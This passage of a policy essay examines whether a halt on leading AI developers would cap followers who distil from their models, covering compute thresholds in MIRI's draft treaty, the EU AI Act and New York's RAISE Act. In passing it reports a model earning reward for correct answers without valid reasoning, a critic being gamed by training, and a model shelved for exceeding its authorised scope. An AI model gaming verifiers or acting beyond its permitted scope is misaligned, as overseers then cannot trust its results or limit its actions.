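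Even these checks are imperfect. On the hardest competition problems that their trained model solved, Yue and colleagues found sound reasoning for only four out of six. In the other two, the model reached the correct answer without a valid solution, and a verifier that checked only the answer would have rewarded it. Similarly, unit tests can show that a program gives the right output but not that other engineers can maintain it.

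There is no comparable test for a legal strategy, a hospital's reorganisation plan or the choice of a research project. A developer can use a strong model to judge the student's attempts, and judging an answer is often easier than writing one, so the student may improve for a while. But if the judge is the fixed teacher, it will reward its own systematic errors. If it gets a legal rule wrong, it will give high marks to answers that make the same mistake. Further training can also raise the student's scores without improving its work, as happened with the frozen critic in the GPT-5-Chat experiment.

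Real-world results can provide a better check, but they are usually slow to arrive. A laboratory experiment may take weeks, and a business plan may take years to succeed or fail. A company with many users can learn from which suggestions they accept, although people sometimes accept bad advice. Skills that a student acquires in mathematics and programming may also carry over to other work, but the reinforcement learning experiments described above tested only mathematics, code and visual reasoning.

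A teacher that no longer improves therefore caps a student whose base model is no better than its own, if the student learns only from that teacher and nobody can easily detect the teacher's systematic mistakes. The student also can't learn specific facts that appear in neither the teacher's answers nor its other training data, because no amount of sampling or reasoning will supply them. In mathematics and programming, a fixed teacher's scores are a poor guide to how good its students will become. That depends more on how much computation the students' developers can use for search and reinforcement learning, and on whether they can keep finding harder problems with reliable tests.

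## What would a halt have to freeze for the limit to hold?

To cap distillers, a halt would have to stop their own large training runs and much of their research, as well as the leaders' new models. A halt on the leaders alone would end the supply of better teacher models, but a follower that made even slow progress by itself would eventually pass them. If that progress were very slow, the cap would stay nearly intact for years.

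### The argument for a cap

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Followers depend on the outputs of the leaders' models.
2. A model that no longer improves can't put more into its outputs than it is able to do.
3. Nothing else moves the followers forward.
4. A halt on the leaders therefore limits everyone.

A halt would cap followers only if their progress stopped without new teacher data. The best evidence that they depend on teacher models is their behavior. Chinese laboratories allegedly ran thousands of fake accounts to reach American models, and better safeguards have reportedly delayed Zhipu's GLM-5.5. But a laboratory would go to the same trouble if teacher data only saved it a few months, and DeepSeek has already trained one reasoning model by reinforcement learning without first giving it any worked examples.

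The premise about frozen teachers is close to true by definition, since the teacher wrote everything the distiller collects. However, a distiller who tests the answers can add information the teacher lacked. People can also get more out of a model whose weights are frozen by giving it better tools or letting it reason for longer. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the definition of methods for creating frontier models excludes prompting and other techniques that leave the weights unchanged. In their commentary, they propose restricting research into better ways of running models, but customers could still use more computation on each question with existing methods.

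The weakest claim is that only distillation moves followers forward. A follower can also pretrain a larger base model, train against unit tests, improve its architecture or hire researchers who lost their jobs because of the halt. The best defence of the claim is that most of these steps require computing power, which the United States is trying to keep from Chinese laboratories. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that he expects the performance gap to widen in the near term. Paul Triolo, a consultant, called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

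But Chan's forecast is about leaders who keep improving. Once they stop, a follower with few chips still gains on them, but more slowly. Chan also expects the Chinese industry to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time as it moves to domestic chips. So the premise could hold for long only if the halt itself restricted what followers may train.

### A simple model of catching up

A small calculation shows how much depends on the follower's own progress. The numbers are invented for illustration, although they are of roughly the same size as those on Epoch's capability index. While the follower is behind,

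follower's gain per year = g + k · (leader's score − follower's score)

The number of points the follower would gain each year on its own is g, and k measures how much it benefits from being behind. Once the follower catches up, the second term is zero because there is nothing left to copy.

Suppose the leader gains 15 points a year and the follower stays 5 points, or four months, behind. The follower must then also gain 15 points a year. If it gains g points a year from its own work and k points a year for each point of the gap, then g + 5k = 15. If g is 0, k is 3, and the follower depends entirely on the leader. If g is 7.5, k is 1.5, and half of the follower's progress is its own. Any value of g between 0 and 15 has a matching k, so today's lag isn't enough to determine which case is real.

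Now the leader halts. After t years the remaining gap is

gap = (5 + g/k) · e^(−kt) − g/k

With g = 0, this becomes 5 · e^(−3t). The follower is 1.1 points behind after six months and 0.25 behind after a year, and the gap never closes completely. With g = 7.5, the gap is 10 · e^(−1.5t) − 5, which reaches zero after ln 2 / 1.5 = 0.46 years, or about five and a half months. The follower then pulls ahead of the leader at 7.5 points a year.

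| Follower's own progress, g | Matching k | Time until it passes the leader | Position two years after the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | Never | Just below the leader |
| 1 | 2.8 | 12 months | 1 point ahead |
| 3 | 2.4 | 8 months | 4 points ahead |
| 7.5 | 1.5 | 5½ months | 11½ points ahead |
| 15 | 0 | 4 months | 25 points ahead |

The cap strictly holds only in the top row. But with g = 1 it nearly holds, because the best model in the world would then improve by 1 point a year instead of 15. That could be enough for someone who wants a halt to buy time, but not for someone who needs a guarantee.

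A short pause would reveal almost nothing about g. After two weeks, the gap would be 4.46 points if the follower depended entirely on the leader and 4.44 if half its progress were its own, a difference too small for any benchmark to measure. A lasting change in the leader's speed would be more informative. If the leader sped up to 20 points a year, the lag would stay at four months in the first case but grow to five in the second.

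The model also simplifies a lot. Its k includes everything a follower gains from being behind, such as knowing which research directions have worked, and not just distillation. Neither g nor k would stay fixed during a halt. Investors might lose interest in AI, which would lower g, or the leaders' researchers might move to the followers, which would raise it.

The table's five and a half months is close to Scher and colleagues' six-month estimate for an American halt only by coincidence. They also consider a halt by both the United States and China that isn't enforced elsewhere, and expect the next closest developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years. On their account, adding China to the halt changes which developer is the closest follower and how far behind it starts, but doesn't produce a lasting cap.

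### Stopping training, releases or access

The word "halt" can mean at least three policies, which affect distillers differently.

| What stops | Do the leaders keep improving? | Can outsiders query today's best models? | What distillers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training of stronger models | No | Yes | Better teachers |
| Public releases | Yes, in private | Yes | Better teachers, until releases resume |
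| Access to existing models | Only if training continues | No | New answers from closed models |

MIRI's proposal stops training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that under such an agreement, developers could no longer do frontier capabilities research but could still serve their existing models, so distillers would keep every teacher model they have now. The draft has inspectors check whether chips are training new models or only running existing ones. When a teacher model generates answers for a distiller, its owner's chips are only running an existing model, so this check wouldn't catch it.

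A stop on releases is weaker. Only the owner can use an unreleased model to generate training data and grade attempts, so outsiders fall further behind without noticing. But if the owner uses the hidden model to train a smaller one and sells access to it, outsiders can get around the restriction by distilling the smaller one. And when releases resume, distillers get access to all the accumulated progress at once. In the model above, a year without releases would leave the leader with a private model 15 points better than its public one. Once the private model was released, a fully dependent follower would at first improve at about 46 points a year, three times the leader's speed. Real followers probably couldn't learn from a new model that quickly, but most of the delay would still be temporary.

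OpenAI's decisions in 2026 show how pausing training differs from withholding a model. The company paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026) and paused more of its training in September. These pauses delayed future teachers but left existing ones available. OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). That denied distillers a newer teacher, but GPT-6 Astra was still available, and DeepSeek and Moonshot reportedly relied on its answers that autumn. OpenAI acted for safety reasons and other companies kept releasing models, so these decisions are weak evidence of how followers would fare in a general halt.

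Withdrawing access goes further. If it cut k in the model to zero on the day of the halt, a fully dependent follower would stay 5 points behind. But a follower that had been making half of its progress on its own, or 7.5 points a year, would still pass the leader, after eight months instead of five and a half.

In their notes on chip production, Scher and colleagues suggest a partial version, in which the coalition could bar countries outside the agreement from renting chips in member countries or reaching AI models through APIs. That would seriously restrict foreign distillers, but the draft's articles don't require it, and it wouldn't stop distillation inside the coalition. An earlier draft by Miotti and Wasil, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, is much stricter. It would have each country prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI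 systems above a certain threshold. This would remove the teacher models, but also the present-day AI services that MIRI wants people to keep.

### Teachers that remain after the halt

Even if a government closed every API, distillers could still get teacher data from the answers they have already stored and from the open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

Stored answers take up little space. The 190 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to four Chinese laboratories would come to about 1.9 trillion tokens at 10,000 tokens each. At four bytes per token, that is 7.6 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard disk, so no inspector could be confident of finding every copy. A laboratory can also reuse the same answers to train a better base model, which may learn things from them that an earlier one couldn't.

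But stored transcripts can't correct a student model's new mistakes, and they cover only what the developer thought to ask before the halt. They should therefore become less useful as the student learns what they contain.

Open-weight models don't have this limitation. Their users can query them indefinitely and use them as teachers for on-policy distillation. They can also serve as students. A lab that starts with Kimi K3's weights can skip pretraining and fine-tune K3 on stored answers from a closed model that is better at some tasks.

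Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that developers had trained with more computation than the draft would allow for a new one. Because many of these models have public weights, the researchers consider it infeasible to stop people from using them, but feasible to stop large modifications. Everyone could therefore still use the best open-weight model available on the day of the halt, however capable the leaders' closed models are. If that model trails the closed ones by only a few months, withdrawing access to the closed models could protect at most those few months of progress.

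### What the rules would count

Most rules on advanced AI are based on training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. Distillation makes this measure a less reliable guide to what a model can do, because the student model benefits from computation that somebody else used to train the teacher.

| Rule | Threshold and consequence | Counts the teacher's own training? | Counts the writing of the training text? |
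|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10²⁴ FLOP for a new model and 10²³ for changes to an old one, both prohibited above | No | Not explicitly |
| EU AI Act, under the Commission's guidelines | 10²⁵ FLOP, extra safety duties above | No | Yes, if the text isn't public |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ FLOP, transparency duties for developers | No | Not explicitly |

Only MIRI's draft would limit what developers may train. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, gives the same limits as the original draft. Training runs above 10²² FLOP would also need monitoring and approval. The draft's articles on definitions, training and research don't mention distillation, but they cover it indirectly. Any training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training, so the 10²³ FLOP limit on post-training would apply to anyone who fine-tunes an old open-weight model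 on a teacher model's answers.

That limit would allow a lot of training. Each token takes about six operations per weight to train on, so a model that uses 37 billion weights per token, as DeepSeek's V3 does, needs about 2.2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. It could train on 45 billion tokens, more than twice as many as in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set, before it needed any approval, and on 450 billion before the prohibition applied. Training the 32-billion-weight model distilled from R1 for one pass over its roughly 4 billion tokens of text would take less than a tenth of the computation that triggers monitoring.

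Above 10²² FLOP, inspectors would see all the training code and data, and either American or Chinese inspectors could refuse permission. They could easily recognise a large collection of another model's answers. But they would have to decide whether to object, because the draft allows monitored runs to use techniques on an approved list and doesn't specify whether distillation would be on it. MIRI explains elsewhere that the list could include methods that existed before the agreement, as distillation did. The articles also set limits per run and don't specify how to count successive fine-tuning runs on the same model. Negotiators could close both gaps by naming distillation in the agreement and adding successive runs together.

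The limit on new models does much more to hold followers back than freezing the teachers does. V3's pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times what the draft would allow, so a laboratory under the agreement couldn't legally pretrain a base model that large, with or without a teacher. If the cap held under MIRI's plan, it would hold mainly because the agreement restricts followers directly.

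The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and requires its developer to test the model, report serious incidents and secure it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should count the computation used to generate any synthetic training data that isn't publicly accessible, including samples it discards. If it generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. The developer need not count the computation used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data or to train a "parent" model that it distils.

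Generating the teacher's answers would add little to a distiller's compute count. Suppose the teacher uses 100 billion weights for each token (an invented figure). At about two operations per weight, 16 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens would take about 3 × 10²² FLOP, which is 1 per cent of V3's pretraining and 0.3 per cent of the European threshold. An outside distiller would have to guess the number, since providers rarely publish the size of their models. A laboratory could avoid counting this compute altogether if somebody published the answers first.

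If the Commission counted the parent's training instead, almost any student of a frontier model would cross the threshold, however small and specialised. Leaving it out is therefore reasonable, but it means a powerful student can stay below the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, and its guidelines don't bind the courts.

New York's legislators tried to include distillation in the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act of 2025, which covered models made by "knowledge distillation" from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) gives the definition of the term as a supervised technique that uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. The clause would have missed many of the cases in the present dispute.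 A few million dollars buys a very large set of answers, and fine-tuning on them costs far less, so the total can stay below the threshold. Reinforcement learning graded by a teacher model isn't a supervised technique. The definition also requires the student to be smaller than the teacher, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, may not be smaller than its alleged teachers.

The amended Act dropped the clause, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports and the text of the amendment confirms. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model only by whether its training compute, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI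 Models*. Companies that only build on other developers' models through an API aren't frontier developers, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A distiller does train a model, but the Act covers the distiller only if that model's own training exceeds the threshold, which is about 30 times the compute used to train V3.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, records a dispute over whether thresholds should count only pretraining or also later improvements and the computation a model uses when it runs. Leaving out post-training would exempt most distillation.

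### Could inspectors find a small distillation run?

Inspectors would probably not find a small distillation run by looking for the chips. Scher and colleagues think it is easy to locate data centres with 100,000 chips and probably fairly easy with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think anything below 100 may be quite difficult. Their draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. A cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI concedes in its explanation of the thresholds that even this limit probably can't be reliably enforced.

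The s1 project used distillation to train a 32-billion-weight model on 16 H100s in 26 minutes. Scher and colleagues estimate that a cluster of this size needs 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit for new models. They consider two years impractical for a violator. But at the same speed, the cluster would reach 10²³ FLOP, the limit for modifying old models, in 73 days. Its slowness is therefore much less of an obstacle to an illegal post-training run than to training an illegal new model.

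The draft's memory limit is a more effective obstacle. It caps unmonitored clusters at 1,280 gigabytes. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes per weight to store the model and the training program's working data, so a 32-billion-weight student takes about 512 gigabytes and fits. V3, with 671 billion weights, would need more than 10,000 gigabytes. Methods that train only a small set of added weights might fit V3 within the limit, but they change the model less thoroughly. A hidden distiller is therefore much more likely to end up with a capable small model than with a rival to frontier models.

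Watching researchers wouldn't help much either. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to keep in touch with many of them. But they estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and a distiller can come from this much larger group. A small university team built Alpaca, for example.

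Inspectors would have a better chance of catching distillation at other points. A provider can notice someone collecting its model's answers, unless the distiller uses stored data or an open-weight teacher. Colleagues can report a secret project, and the draft offers whistleblowers protection and asylum. A company that wants to sell its student has to show it to customers, and testers could then ask how so little declared training produced such a good model. An army or intelligence service that kept its student secret would avoid that last check.

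### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

A halt could hold the best models at their present level while more and more people became able to reproduce them. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. MIRI says more recent data suggest a much faster decline. If the requirement falls by a factor r each year, a model that originally took C₀ operations comes within a limit C after

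years = ln(C₀/C) / ln r

The table applies this to V3 and to a hypothetical model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, using Ho and colleagues' rate and a hypothetical faster one.

| Model and limit | Threefold a year | Tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| V3's level within 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.0 years | 0.5 years |
| V3's level within 10²² FLOP | 5.2 years | 2.5 years |
| The 10²⁶ model's level within 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.2 years | 2.0 years |
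| The 10²⁶ model's level within 10²² FLOP | 8.4 years | 4.0 years |

On the faster assumption, a legal training run could match the 10²⁶ model two years after the halt, and an unmonitored run could do so after four. This is MIRI's main reason for restricting research as well as training. Scher and colleagues warn that without such restrictions, consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. They also note that progress can come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of progress.

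These rates were measured while both methods and teachers were improving, so they may not continue through a halt. Ho and colleagues' data cover language models from 2012 to 2023, most of which came out before training on a chatbot's answers was common. Better teachers can therefore explain little of the threefold rate. A halt on the leaders alone wouldn't necessarily slow it much, except by ending the leaders' own discoveries.

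The faster recent decline in cost is less certain to continue during a halt. It reflects better data as well as better algorithms, and some of that data probably came from stronger models. The first teacher model with a certain ability makes that ability much cheaper to reproduce, but a second teacher of the same quality adds little. During a halt, followers could still use whatever savings they haven't yet taken from today's teachers. After that, only better methods, cheaper chips and the work of their own student models could lower the cost further.

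MIRI's draft would restrict research on the methods and on more efficient chips. A halt covering only the leading companies' models would leave followers free to do both kinds of research.
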